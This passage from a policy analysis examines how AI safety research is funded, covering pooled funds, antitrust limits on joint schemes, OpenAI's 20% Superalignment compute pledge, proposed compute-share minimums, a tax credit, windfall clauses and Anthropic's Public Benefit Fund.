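| Amazon | – | Backer from the launch, sum unpublished |
| Meta | – | – |

All six companies belong to the Frontier Model Forum, and any of them can read and use the research that either fund's grantees publish. A company with a dash isn't necessarily free riding. Google may well spend more on its own safety research than both funds together, and a company can reasonably prefer one fund to another. But readers can't tell from the public record whether a company pays its share elsewhere or doesn't pay. With one exception, even the amounts donors gave are secret, so no donor can show that it gave more than its rivals or has to explain why it gave less.

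### Who chooses the research

Pooling makes it harder for a developer to favour projects that suit it, because the money reaches researchers through a common process, though how much harder depends on how the fund is set up.

The AI Safety Fund began with an outside administrator, but AI companies were never fully excluded. Its advisory committee was to include both independent experts and experts from AI companies. The Meridian Institute's *Meridian Partner, Frontier Model Forum, Launches New AI Safety Fund* (2023) also describes a plan to draw on the technical expertise of the Forum's member companies. There is good reason to consult them, since few people know more about testing these models, but doing so gives the companies a voice in research that may embarrass them.

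The fund has also had no outside administrator since 2025. It is now managed by the Forum, an association of the companies whose models the grantees study. The Forum's announcement described the selection of the 11 grantees as rigorous but did not name the reviewers, and it is unclear whether Meridian or the Forum made the final choices. None of this shows that a company blocked or favoured a project, but an applicant who plans to publish unflattering results about a member's model would still have some reason to wonder whether that would hurt their chances.

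The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, runs the Alignment Project and uses a more elaborate procedure. Institute staff called research sponsors first judged short proposals on relevance, feasibility, innovation, practical use and the quality of the team, then spent several weeks helping shortlisted applicants improve their plans. To avoid advocacy for favourites, the sponsors did not sit on the panel that assessed the full proposals, and a separate selection board made the funding decisions. The institute described this procedure to applicants in *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025), where it also promised to consider conflicts of interest from the first review onwards.

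Conflicts of that kind need not involve a payer. Yoshua Bengio sits on the project's advisory board, and LawZero, the non-profit he founded, won one of the 60 grants. The overlap may have had no effect, since the advisers guide the programme's direction and the selection board decides on grants, but the conflict rules have to handle such cases.

The rules also let funders influence selection. The UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* states that each funder "may review and score applications according to their own criteria", and the final decisions take those reviews into account. Since every application also had to pass the common criteria, this looks more like a power to withhold one's own money than to push through a weak proposal, but funders can still use it to choose among good ones. OpenAI has stated that its gift does not influence selection, but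 the general rules do not require the same of other funders.

Publication is not guaranteed either. The institute told applicants that it would decide on any restrictions case by case, depending on the funder and the type of project. It expected venture-backed projects to raise additional concerns about commercial information. Grantees own what they invent, and the Alignment Project receives a free licence to use it. For a fund that exists to produce public goods, a better default would be to require publication, with exceptions for dangerous findings.

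### What stays voluntary

Of the eight parts of a contribution rule described earlier, these funds settle only who spends the money, and they settle that only partly. They have no published contribution base or rate, and no penalty for a company that stops giving. Each donor decides how much to give, when to give, and whether to give again.

This leaves researchers unsure of next year's funding. The institute recommended that projects last between 6 and 24 months, or only 4 to 6 months where it paid for them directly. It normally pays monthly in arrears, once the grantee has reported on its milestones. A university can cover a salary for a month or two while it waits, but a small non-profit may struggle to. Neither can sensibly offer a five-year post based on a programme that might not reopen.

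Voluntary funds can start quickly. The four companies started the AI Safety Fund without legislation and without agreeing publicly on how to divide the cost. The Alignment Project grew from £15 million to £27 million in about seven months. Developers might have spent those seven months arguing over a contribution schedule. But the sums were small and came with no promise to continue, so Fearon's caution about easy agreements applies.

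### Competition law

Any joint payment scheme among developers is an agreement among competitors, and such agreements come under close scrutiny in competition law (antitrust law in the United States). Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements in restraint of trade. As the lawyer Nicholas Felstead explains in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025), courts normally condemn agreements to fix prices, limit output or divide markets without considering whether they had any benefits. They judge most other agreements by the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits for competition against the harm.

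Paying outsiders to do safety research does not obviously restrain trade. Felstead mentions the AI Safety Fund as an example of cooperation and calls initiatives like the Forum laudable. He thinks courts would probably uphold most safety collaboration, including joint testing. But he worries that legal uncertainty alone may deter companies, a concern he repeats in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (2026). An investigation is expensive even for a company that wins, and private parties and state attorneys general can sue, as can the federal agencies. The agencies added to the uncertainty in December 2024 by withdrawing their guidelines on collaboration between competitors.

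The issue became a public dispute in September 2026, after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down. He asked the American government to "mediate or at least enable" cooperation on safety (Yildirim 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google Join Forces for Safety as Antitrust Concerns Mount*). Anthropic had proposed a limited antitrust waiver. But OpenAI's head of policy, Chris Lehane, said the companies did not need one to work together on safety (Business Today, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have been discussing AI safety and risks*). Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the industry's request for an exemption a ruse.

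Antitrust officials of both parties were nearly as sceptical. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* collects their responses. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, said that "regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging". Jonathan Kanter, who led the Justice Department's Antitrust Division under President Biden, argued that legitimate safety work needs no exemption because the law does not prohibit it. The division's current head, Stanley Woodward, offered a meeting to any developer with a concern, and the department was reportedly considering new guidance.

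Most of the antitrust argument concerns agreements to slow AI development. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* finds significant antitrust problems in agreements to delay new models because they can look like agreements to limit output. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked its contributors in November whether safety cooperation needs special protection, but the question was about companies that coordinate the release of new capabilities. A joint research fund is much easier to defend under antitrust law, and developers who cite that law as a reason not to pay into one should have to explain which rule they think they might break.

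The National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993 requires courts to apply the rule of reason when companies make or carry out a contract for a joint research venture. If the companies notify the two federal agencies, anyone who sues them successfully can recover only the actual loss, not the usual triple damages. A fund that commissions experiments and tests would seem to qualify, though Felstead does not examine that case.

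A contribution schedule would need more care than a round of gifts, because companies that sign one have clearly agreed with one another, while companies that donate separately to a government programme, at different times and in different amounts, may not have. If payments depend on revenue or development spending, somebody must also collect figures that rivals should not see. The 1993 act does not protect exchanges of information about costs and sales unless the venture reasonably requires them. An independent accountant could solve this by collecting each company's figures in confidence and telling it only what it owes.

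Agreements on prices carry more legal risk. Felstead warns that developers could break the law by promising not to undercut one another so that each can afford its safety research, however good their intentions. Signatories could therefore agree on what to pay into a fund but not on how to recover the money from customers. The legal risk also depends on how contributions are calculated. A fixed annual sum does not change the cost of training one more model, whereas a 1% charge on development spending adds $1 million to every $100 million project. An opponent could call that charge a private tax that competitors use to discourage each other's output. This argument looks weak at 1% but would grow stronger as the rate rose.

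Penalizing developers that don't join creates another risk. Developers might attract members by sharing the fund's results only with those who pay, but a rival without access could complain that its members were shutting it out of the market. Publishing the results would remove most of the grounds for that complaint, but it would also remove one of the few rewards for joining.

Developers could ask the Justice Department for a business review, in which it says how it would likely respond to a specific plan, but this would not stop a private lawsuit. A levy would largely avoid the antitrust risk, because the companies would be obeying a law rather than an agreement among themselves. Felstead similarly argues that pauses in development would not violate antitrust law if a law or regulation required them.

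## Reserving a fixed share of a developer's own compute for safety research

The AI Safety Fund and the Alignment Project depend on what developers choose to give. A developer can also reserve part of its own compute for safety research. This requires no agreement with rivals about who pays what, but the developer has to keep that compute reserved when its product teams want the same chips.

### OpenAI's 20% pledge

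In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment and gave it four years to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), OpenAI pledged "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to that problem. Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, and Jan Leike led the team. OpenAI called the team its main bet but expected many others in the company to contribute. It said the work was in addition to its existing efforts to make products such as ChatGPT safe, and it planned to share the results widely.

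The words "secured to date" tie the promise to the compute OpenAI had in July 2023, however much it acquired later. Suppose the company had 100 units of compute then and doubled its total every year. The pledged fifth would be 20 units. After three years OpenAI would have 800 units, and the 20 would be 2.5% of them. Anyone who thought the pledge meant a fifth of all OpenAI's compute would then be overestimating it eightfold.

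Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, reported that the team never got close to the promised amount. According to his half-dozen unnamed sources, it received a much smaller allocation from the ordinary compute budget, which OpenAI reassessed every quarter. When the team asked for extra chips between budgets, senior managers routinely refused. The team published experiments on using a weaker model to control a stronger one, but one source said the shortage held back its more ambitious ideas. The *New Yorker* later put the team's share at around 1–2%, on the oldest hardware, according to Tech Brew.

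Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded their team of about 25 people. According to Holmes in *Why OpenAI’s Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, the company said it had folded the team's members into its broader research arm. Leike wrote publicly that his team had sometimes struggled for compute. Saunders (2024), a former OpenAI employee, told a Senate committee that the team's leaders and many key researchers had left after struggling to get the resources they needed.

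The shortage is well attested, because two people described it on the record. The evidence for the percentages is weaker, since it comes from anonymous sources and a second-hand report. Kahn's sources feared losing their jobs or their shares in the company, and OpenAI did not answer his questions.

In July 2024, five senators wrote to OpenAI asking whether it would honour the pledge and, if not, what share of its compute went to safety research (Office of Senator Schatz, 2024). The company replied that it would continue to uphold its promise of 20% over multiple years, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says dedicated to safety in letter to US lawmakers* (2024). Sam Altman, its chief executive, then wrote that the 20% was for safety efforts "across the entire company", according to NDTV's *OpenAI says dedicated to safety in letter to US lawmakers*.

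Altman had a point, because the announcement never reserved the compute for one team. However, it reserved the compute for controlling superintelligent systems and treated the safety of current products as separate. If work on current products also counts, OpenAI could keep its promise without giving any additional compute to the research it had announced. The four-year period runs until July 2027, so it is too early to say that the company has broken the literal pledge.

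### What the pledge left to negotiation

OpenAI fixed a percentage and a final date but no yearly schedule. One of Kahn's sources said nobody told the team whether to expect 20% each year, 5% each year, or 1–2% for three years and most of the compute in the fourth. So the team had to argue for its allocation at every quarterly budget. An advance rule is supposed to replace this kind of case-by-case negotiation, which here took place inside one company.

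Kahn's sources considered Sutskever the only person on the team with enough influence to win it compute. In November 2023 he voted with other board members to dismiss Altman, who returned within days, and Sutskever never came back to work. Five of the sources said the team's compute shortages got worse after the board fight, although another said the team had faced them from the start.

Nobody outside OpenAI could track how much compute the company had secured or how much it had handed over, because it named no public measure of either and gave no auditor the right to check. It also set no penalty for falling short. If it did fall short, the team's leaders could do little more than resign and complain in public.

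OpenAI could have let outsiders check its promise without making it much longer. For example, it could have promised superintelligence research at least 20% of its July 2023 capacity in every quarter until July 2027, with an outside auditor publishing the figure. If it missed the target, it could have been required to give the missing compute to outside researchers the following quarter. The promised amount would still have shrunk relative to the company's total compute, but Leike could have planned experiments around it.

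### A third of the budget, and minimum shares set by law

According to Gan, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues called in 2024 for a larger share, at least a third of AI research and development budgets, to go to safety and ethical use. Those budgets cover salaries and data as well as compute, and "ethical use" can include much besides safety research.

As of late 2026, the call appears to remain a recommendation. Anthropic estimated that safety research used 6% of its research compute during one week in July. That is less than a fifth of the recommended third, though the estimate covers only compute and not the whole budget. In September 2026, six AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to internal controls and independent audits. Gan points out that it sets aside no compute for safety research.

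*How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals that the forecasting group AI Futures Project put together in about a week in the summer of 2026, recommends a legal minimum. Developers would have to use at least 70% of their compute to serve outside customers and at least 25% for safety research that they publish, leaving at most 5% for capability research. Safety would then receive at least five times as much compute as capability research, well beyond Bengio's third. The requirement would take effect once AI can fully automate software engineering, which the group's members expect between 2027 and 2030, based on their median forecasts.

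AI Futures Project doubts that a regulator could reliably tell safety research from capability research, since most projects will probably mix the two and the company knows far more about them. So auditors would mainly check that the company had published its code and results. A company that used the safety quota to improve its models would fund the work alone but share the benefit with every competitor. Publication is a weaker deterrent if rivals lack the chips or staff to use the research.

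Companies could also donate the compute to outside safety nonprofits. The reserved share would then work much like a contribution to a common fund, but in computing time instead of money.

The group acknowledges that publishing everything would lead companies to keep their best code out of safety experiments, making the results less relevant to the models that matter. It therefore suggests starting with a minimum of about 5%, low enough to do little damage even if companies used all of it on capabilities. Auditors could approve exceptions to publication, such as for code that reveals a model's design. The minimum would rise towards 25% only once the arrangement produced useful safety work.

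A developer could also get around the customer quota by selling computing time to a friendly company, having it generate training data, and buying the data back. AI Futures Project would forbid developers to buy AI-generated data from outside or to train on customer data. Another objection applies to any constant percentage. By the group's own modelling, most of the time gained comes while AI systems are still relatively weak, but extra time would be more valuable later, when the systems are more dangerous and more useful for research. The group would therefore eventually prefer a legal limit on each company's assessed risk, though compute shares are easier to verify and harder for a government to use against a company it dislikes.

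Fist, Khan and colleagues (2026) propose a conditional version in *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?*, written for the Institute for Progress, a think tank. The government would specify which kinds of automated AI research are likely to create severe risks, and set thresholds for them. If a company passed a threshold, incentives would encourage it to move compute and staff away from that research. Those resources could go to safety, to society's defences against AI misuse, or to serving customers and building new applications.

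The scheme has a political advantage because people who doubt that automated research will ever become dangerous can accept a rule they expect never to apply, much as developers can more easily agree on a levy before they know who will pay it. But Fist and colleagues leave the thresholds, incentives and amounts for later. A company could also comply by using every freed chip to serve customers, so the scheme guarantees less capability research but not more safety research.

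### Who gives up the compute

In Gan's model, extra safety compute has to come from customers or from capability research, and the question is which of them should give it up. With x as the share of compute for capability research, s for safety research and i for customers,

x + s + i = 1

The starting shares are 50%, 5% and 45%. The model covers the period from AI that automates coding to AI that outperforms top experts at virtually everything, which lasts 18 months at full speed. During that time people may permanently lose control of AI. Safety research builds up knowledge that reduces the danger at every later date, and it does so at a rate, relative to the starting rate, of

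y = ½ + ½ √(s / 0.05)

Half of what the company learns about safety comes from watching its deployed models, which needs no dedicated compute. The other half comes from dedicated compute, which has diminishing returns, so nearly tripling the safety share from 5% to 14.8% speeds up learning by only 36%.

Customers' benefit also rises with the square root of their compute. If the company takes the extra 9.8 percentage points from them, they lose over a fifth of their compute but only about 11.5% of their benefit. Gan uses that loss as the main budget for comparing policies.

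If the company gives safety one more percentage point of its compute, taking it from capability research reduces the danger by 25% more than taking it from customers. Each stage of AI progress then arrives slightly later, with the last delayed by about 0.11 months. Researchers have learned more by the time each stage arrives, and this outweighs the longer exposure to risk along the way.

That delay makes customers wait longer for the chips that may become available to serve them once capability research is finished. If customers can use all the freed chips, taking compute from customers is better, removing 0.084 units of danger per unit of lost service, compared with 0.062 for slowing research. If they can use none, slowing research is better, removing 0.111. The two sources are equally effective if customers end up with 63.5% of all compute.

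The answer also depends on how the company divides its compute today. When capability research already takes a large share, one percentage point is a small part of it, and losing that point delays the research only a little. In Gan's model, when research takes more than 64% of compute, slowing it is the better choice whatever happens to the freed chips. This threshold is close to the break-even figure only by coincidence.

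Anthropic's stock-market filing suggests that the company may be above the 64% line. Paying customers accounted for at most 27% of its compute spending in the first half of 2026, which leaves at least 73% for everything else. From those accounts, Gan concludes that extra safety compute should come from capability research. But that remainder also includes free users, internal use and some safety work. If these took more than nine points of the 73, the research share would be below 64%. The equivalent figure for 2025 was 62%, which is below the line. Estimates for OpenAI fell from about three quarters of compute spending in 2024 to about half in 2025. A regulator following the model could therefore have to reverse its position from one year to the next.

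Gan's findings on timing are more relevant to pledges. Gan assumes a 75% chance of catastrophe, taken from AI Futures Project's worked example. A constant safety share of 14.8% lowers it to 58%. A share that starts above a third and falls to 5% by the halfway point of AI progress lowers it to 51%, with the same loss to customers, because knowledge gained early protects against more of the later danger. By this reasoning, leaving most of a four-year pledge to its last year is about the worst way to keep it. AI Futures Project's gradual increase from 5% to 25% is also backwards, unless the trial period ends before the dangerous stage begins. The group does recommend piloting a minimum share of 5–20% now.

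Gan also tests what a regulator loses by fixing constant shares before knowing how well safety research works. In ten versions of the model, at the main budget, the rule chosen in advance came within 0.15 percentage points of the best constant rule considered for each version. In the other three, where safety work also speeds up capabilities, the loss was as high as 5.9 points. These results give some support for committing early, but the model assumes that the commitment will be kept.

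In the model, the regulator can see how the developer uses its compute and enforce the shares, and the developer has no interests of its own. These conditions were missing at OpenAI. The model has only one developer, and a 12-month limit on delay stands in for competitors. Compute doubles every six months whatever the rule, and the danger ends when the final stage arrives. The results depend most on how the model values customer services. If additional compute loses its value to customers faster than the square root implies, the break-even point can rise above 100%, and slowing research is then always the better choice. Gan's percentages therefore follow from one set of assumptions and are not forecasts.

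### What counts as safety compute

All these schemes require someone to measure a developer's safety compute, but developers do not account for it separately. Anthropic runs its compute as a single pool and, according to the filing that Gan quotes, assesses it "on a total basis rather than by individual workload". Its 6% estimate is based on best-effort labels.

Whether a developer meets its target can depend more on how safety research is defined than on what the developer does. A developer might use 6% of its research compute for work that only improves safety, 14% for work that improves both safety and capabilities, and 80% for work that only improves capabilities. Its safety share would be 6% under a strict definition and 20% under a generous one that includes the work with both benefits. It would meet a 20% target like OpenAI's under the generous definition but miss it by more than two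 thirds under the strict one.

Monitoring raises a similar difficulty. A developer can run a second model over every customer conversation to catch misuse. This may well make the product safer, but the compute it takes grows with the developer's sales. If it counts towards a promise of "safety efforts", monitoring a popular chatbot could use much of the reserved share and leave little for research.

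Casper and colleagues wrote their accounting principles for laws with size thresholds, which give developers a reason to understate their size. A minimum safety share would give developers a reason to overstate their safety work and understate their total compute. Some of the principles suit both cases. For example, counting abandoned training runs would stop a developer from leaving them out to shrink its total.

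The exemption for work that only reduces risks to society needs more care. Casper and colleagues give as examples removing child abuse material from training data, training models to refuse criminal requests and testing for national security risks. As a definition of safety research, the exemption would be hard to abuse because they require an auditable report. But it would exclude any method that makes a model both safer and more useful, and it would include routine filtering that teaches researchers nothing new. A safety-share rule would probably need separate categories for pure safety research, mixed research and routine protection, so that a developer couldn't meet a research target with filtering.

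Casper and colleagues also recommend separate thresholds for cost and compute, because a company can keep one low while the other is high. A safety share needs the same treatment, as the *New Yorker*'s detail about old hardware illustrates. If a team holds 10% of a company's chips, but each is a third as fast as the company's other chips, the team has less than 4% of the computing power. Casper and colleagues would allow estimates where exact figures are unavailable, with official guidance on methods and margins of error. They would also have regulators revise the standards as often as every three or six months.

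Reserving a share of compute for safety research helps only if someone outside the company can see the figures. AI Futures Project proposes placing auditors inside each developer, with access similar to an employee's. Fist and colleagues want companies to publish how they divide compute among tasks, but oppose making this compulsory. Their example tasks include several kinds of training and commercial use, but don't list safety research separately, so a company could follow their suggestion fully without letting outsiders work out its safety share.

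### A tax credit for increases

*AI Security Tax Incentive*, by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, cites the end of the Superalignment team as a reason for a different approach, with no required minimum and the American government paying part of the cost. Companies would get a 25% tax credit for research on AI security and responsible development if they spent more on it than in the previous year. They would have to publish their findings, with redactions for security, and maintain a public policy on how they manage risk. The credit would expire after ten years.

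The proposal is somewhat unclear about whether the credit applies only to the increase in qualifying spending or to all of it once that spending has risen. A company that raised its spending from $400 million to $500 million would receive $25 million in the first case and $125 million in the second.

If a 25% credit applies only to increases in spending, the incentive is much weaker than 25%. An extra dollar this year earns 25 cents, but it also raises next year's baseline by a dollar. A company that expects to exceed the baseline again therefore loses 25 cents of next year's credit, worth about 23 cents today at a discount rate of 10%, so its net gain is about two cents. The credit also rewards irregular spending. A company that alternated between $300 million and $500 million would collect $50 million every second year, while one that spent $400 million every year would collect nothing.

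If the credit applies to the whole amount, these problems largely disappear, but the credit creates a cliff. A company spending $400 million could gain $100 million by spending one dollar more than last year, or lose the entire credit by spending slightly less. It would have a strong reason to grow its safety budget slowly and avoid large, temporary investments.

In either case, a tax credit is worth little to a company that owes no tax, unless the government refunds the unused part or lets the company carry it forward. Anthropic, for instance, reported an operating loss for the first half of 2026. The definition of qualifying research is also broad. Besides alignment and protection against attacks, its eight areas include data privacy, bias and human-AI collaboration, which many companies would fund anyway.

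Even at its full value, the credit would not make published research profitable for any of the four developers in the earlier example. A company there got back 40 cents for each dollar it spent on such research. The credit would raise that to 65 cents, leaving a loss of 35 cents. It could change a decision only where research already returns at least 75 cents on the dollar. Work on human feedback is more likely to reach that level than the study of deceptive models, because it also improves the product.

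## Contributions that rise with a company's success: the windfall clause and Anthropic's fund

A windfall clause costs a developer nothing unless it becomes extraordinarily rich, whereas reserving compute for safety uses its resources from the first day. Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed the clause in *The Windfall Clause* (2019) and developed it in a longer report the next year. They define it as an advance commitment to donate a significant part of any extremely large profits, meaning profits that no firm could earn without economically transformative breakthroughs in AI. The donations would benefit humanity broadly, with particular attention to the harms of the AI that produced the windfall. Safety research could qualify for donations, but the clause doesn't reserve a share for it.

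Anthropic announced a related arrangement in October 2026. It promised shares instead of profits, so the gift has value long before any windfall arrives.

### How the payments rise

A windfall clause measures a company's annual profit against gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year, so the threshold rises with the world economy. The World Bank put gross world product at $118 trillion for 2025, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*. The longer report by O'Keefe and colleagues illustrates the clause with a schedule of four brackets.

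| Profit as a share of world output | In dollars | Rate on profit within the bracket |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.1% | Up to $118 billion | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | $118 billion to $1.18 trillion | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | $1.18 trillion to $11.8 trillion | 20% |
| Above 10% | More than $11.8 trillion | 50% |

A company with a profit of $2 trillion would owe nothing on the first $118 billion. It would owe 1% of the next $1,062 billion, which is $10.6 billion, and 20% of the remaining $820 billion, which is $164 billion. The total is about $175 billion, or 8.7% of its profit. A company with a profit of $500 billion would owe $3.8 billion. As with income tax, each rate applies only to the profit inside its bracket, so earning more never leaves a company with less.

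Anthropic would owe nothing under the windfall clause. In the first nine months of 2026, it had an operating loss of $1.3 billion on revenue of roughly $33 billion, according to TheWrap's *Anthropic Prices Blockbuster IPO at $83 a Share, Defying AI Bubble Fears*. Even if all that revenue had been profit, it would have fallen far short of the first threshold.

### Promising before anyone has won

The promise is cheap to make early because each company will probably never have to keep it. Suppose five developers each have a 2% chance of one day earning $2 trillion a year. If all five sign, each accepts an expected cost of $3.5 billion a year and can expect its four rivals to pay a total of $14 billion a year. If they wait until one developer has a 90% chance and the others have none, signing would cost the leader an expected $157 billion a year, and it could expect nothing from the rest. Agreeing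 on a rule before anyone knows whom it will favour generally has this advantage, which is unusually large here because of the sums involved.

An early agreement can leave out companies founded later. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, two years after O'Keefe and colleagues first published their proposal. Even if every leading developer had signed a windfall clause in 2019, it would not have covered Anthropic, now one of the companies most likely to earn a windfall. The signatories would have needed a way to bring in newcomers, who could then have held out for better terms.

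*Democratising AI* (2023) presents the clause as a middle way, given the concern that taxes may not capture enough of a monopolist's windfall. Signing would also let a company show its commitment to the common good, which could help it recruit staff or win over a sceptical government while the payments are still hypothetical.

The clause might also make competition safer. Suppose two equally matched developers race for a prize worth 100, and the loser gets nothing. A developer that skips precautions while its rival is careful raises its chance of winning from 50% to 60%. But if a developer that skipped precautions wins, there is a 15% chance of a disaster that leaves both with nothing. Now suppose the winner donates half the prize, and both developers value each donated dollar at 50 cents because they care about what it buys. The winner then gets the equivalent of 75 and the loser the equivalent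 of 25. The table shows what one developer can expect from each choice.

| Choice | If the rival is careful | If the rival skips precautions |
|---|---|---|
| No clause: be careful | 50 | 40 |
| No clause: skip precautions | 51 | 42.5 |
| Half donated: be careful | 50 | 42.75 |
| Half donated: skip precautions | 48.25 | 42.5 |

Without the clause, both developers skip precautions, and each has an expected payoff of 42.5. With it, taking precautions is the better choice whatever the rival does, and each expects 50. Each therefore gains by joining, even though the winner gives away half the prize. This result depends on both developers valuing the donations. If they did not, the clause would make winning less attractive but still leave the loser with nothing, and both would still skip precautions.

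*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds the clause to an existing model of an AI race. In the model, firms benefit from joining in a wide range of scenarios and join more often when the race is more dangerous. They also rarely want to withdraw after learning how capable their rivals are. This result matters most for an early promise, because the likely winner would otherwise be the first to leave. But Bova and colleagues stress that firms must believe one another's commitments, which is hard to arrange in practice.

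### Whether the promise would hold

A windfall clause needs somebody who has the right to sue if the company doesn't pay, and the resources to sue one of the richest organisations in history. It also has to stop the company from moving its profits to an affiliate that never signed the clause.

The definition of profit can also let a company reduce what it owes. Mint reports that Anthropic took a non-cash charge of $94.3 billion in 2026 because its convertible notes and related instruments had risen in value. Suppose a signatory would owe $820 million on $200 billion in operating profit. A similar charge would lower its reported profit to about $106 billion, which is below the threshold, so it would owe nothing even though the charge took no cash. Basing the clause on operating profit would avoid this particular problem.

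OpenAI once had a rule much like a windfall clause. In 2019 it capped its first investors' returns at 100 times what they had put in, with anything above the cap going to the nonprofit that controlled the company. In October 2025, with OpenAI valued at hundreds of billions of dollars, the company replaced the caps with ordinary shares, and the nonprofit received a large stake in the new structure. The parties had renegotiated the promise just as success on the scale it was meant for began to look possible.

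Shareholders might object to a clause that gives away $175 billion a year. Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, lets corporations donate money, but its courts expect the gifts to be reasonable in size. O'Keefe and colleagues think a windfall clause can be compatible with directors' duties. An early promise is easier to defend than a late one, because directors can point to its low expected cost and its immediate benefits for goodwill and recruitment.

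The objection is weaker still for Anthropic, which is a public benefit corporation. Directors of such a company must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people its conduct affects, and a stated public purpose. Anthropic's purpose, according to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity".

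Timing is a more serious problem for safety research. By definition, the money arrives only after somebody has built AI that transforms the economy, and much of the research has to come before that. Gan's model of compute shares likewise favoured early research over late. A developer could also do very well without ever paying. Investors valued Anthropic at roughly $1.4 trillion at its listing in November 2026. At 25 times annual profit, that valuation would require a profit of $56 billion a year, less than half of what would trigger the first payment.

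Shares get around this delay, since their price already reflects the profits that investors expect.

### Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund

On 18 October 2026 Anthropic announced that it would commit 5% of its shares to a new Anthropic Public Benefit Fund if stockholders approved. The board may add another 2% for every 50% increase in the company's value above a baseline, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new ‘public benefit fund’*.

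Anthropic filed its prospectus eight days later. The initial stake was 846,840,960 shares, slightly less than 5% of the total after the offering, counting shares the company had promised but not yet issued. Mint describes these shares as issued to the fund, which suggests that stockholders had approved the plan, but it does not report a vote. Anthropic priced its offering at $83 a share on 18 November. Trading began the next day, according to Negi's *Anthropic IPO & Cap Table* (2026).

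At $83 a share, the fund's shares were worth about $70 billion, nearly 40 times what the eleven philanthropic funders in the *ai safety funder bulletin* expected to give in 2026. A company still losing money could not have paid this out of profits.

Anthropic has not yet donated the stake, because the fund is a limited liability company that Anthropic wholly owns. The shares remain within the company until the fund gives away the shares or the proceeds from selling them. Business Today's *Anthropic commits 5% of its shares to public benefit fund* reports that Anthropic chose this form over an ordinary charity because it allows more kinds of giving, including direct payments to people. The form also avoids the rule that American private foundations must pay out about 5% of their assets each year, which would be $3.5 billion a year on $70 billion.

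Selling the shares will probably take years. Anthropic's whole public offering was 980 million shares, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Prices Class A Common Stock IPO at 83 Dollars Per Share*, and selling the fund's stake at once would put nearly as many on the market. The share price could also fall sharply at a bad time. If an Anthropic model caused a serious accident, the price would probably drop just as the need for safety research became more obvious.

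| Term | What Anthropic had settled |
|---|---|
| Initial stake | 846,840,960 shares |
| Further shares | Up to 2% at each milestone, if the board chooses |
| Political use | No lobbying or political donations, in the United States or abroad |
| Recipients | Examples only |
| Timetable for giving | Not disclosed in October |
| Governance of the fund | Not disclosed in October |

### Nine percent or thirteen

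The phrase "for every 50% increase" can mean two things. If each milestone is 50% above the previous one, the board can add shares when the company reaches 1.5 times the baseline, then 2.25 times, then about 3.4 times. If each milestone instead adds half of the original baseline, the board can add shares at 1.5 times, 2 times, 2.5 times and so on. At three times the baseline, the company has passed two milestones under the first reading and four under the second, so the fund could hold 9% or 13%.

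| Company's value relative to the baseline | Fund's largest stake, compounding milestones | Fund's largest stake, milestones measured from the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 7% | 7% |
| 2 times | 7% | 9% |
| 3 times | 9% | 13% |
| 5 times | 11% | 21% |
| 10 times | 15% | 41% |

These figures assume that the board grants every increase in full and that the company doesn't issue other shares that dilute the fund. The compounding reading seems more likely, because Mint describes the trigger as "each successive 50% rise in share price" and it is hard to believe that Anthropic meant to offer its fund 41% of the company. A ceiling could make the other reading plausible, but as of October, the company had not said whether there would be one.

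If the baseline were the $83 offering price, three times the baseline would be $249 a share, and at that price Anthropic would be worth about $4.2 trillion. The difference between 9% and 13% would then be worth roughly $170 billion.

The milestones also depend on the baseline, which Anthropic did not disclose when it announced the fund. If the baseline is the offering price of $83, the board could first add shares at $124.50. Investors had paid the equivalent of $58.90 a share in May 2026, according to Protos' *Anthropic was keeping its IPO share price secret*. With that price as the baseline, the first milestone would be $88.35, only 6% above the offering price.

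The announcement referred to the company's value, while Mint refers to its share price. Anthropic sold about 956 million new shares in the offering for some $79 billion before fees, and this cash made the company more valuable without raising the value of each existing share. If the milestones are based on the company's total value, Anthropic can move towards the next one by selling shares.

These figures are the most that the board may add. At 1.5 times the offering price, an additional 2% would be worth around $42 billion, but the directors could add less or nothing. Qazinform's *Anthropic pledges shares for public good* reports that Anthropic contrasted its plan with the escalating share awards that other companies give executives, saying it was "instead directing that equity to the public benefit". An executive with such an award is normally entitled to the shares once the company hits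 the target, but the fund has no such right.

The directors may still be more willing than most to give shares away. Under the governance plan in Anthropic's prospectus, the independent Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority of the board, and its trustees are supposed to have no financial interest in the company. The seven founders control 50.1% of the votes on most other shareholder matters, including the election of the remaining directors. They have pledged to give away 80% of their shares, though Mint notes the pledges are not binding.

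The fund therefore has a fixed first payment and an optional schedule of later ones. Anthropic could make the schedule binding by publishing the baseline, choosing one of the two readings, and giving an outside charity the right to claim the shares at each milestone. It could then no longer keep those shares if it needed them to raise money or pay staff.

### Whether the money will reach safety research

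Anthropic has not named safety research among the fund's purposes. Its examples are large donations to traditional nonprofits, direct payments to specific populations, and responses to AI's effects on jobs. The New Indian Express' *Anthropic commits 5% of its stock to a new 'public benefit' fund* quotes the company as saying that "bolder approaches may be needed" on jobs than the $200 million it has already committed. A safety research nonprofit could presumably receive a donation, but Anthropic has not promised one.

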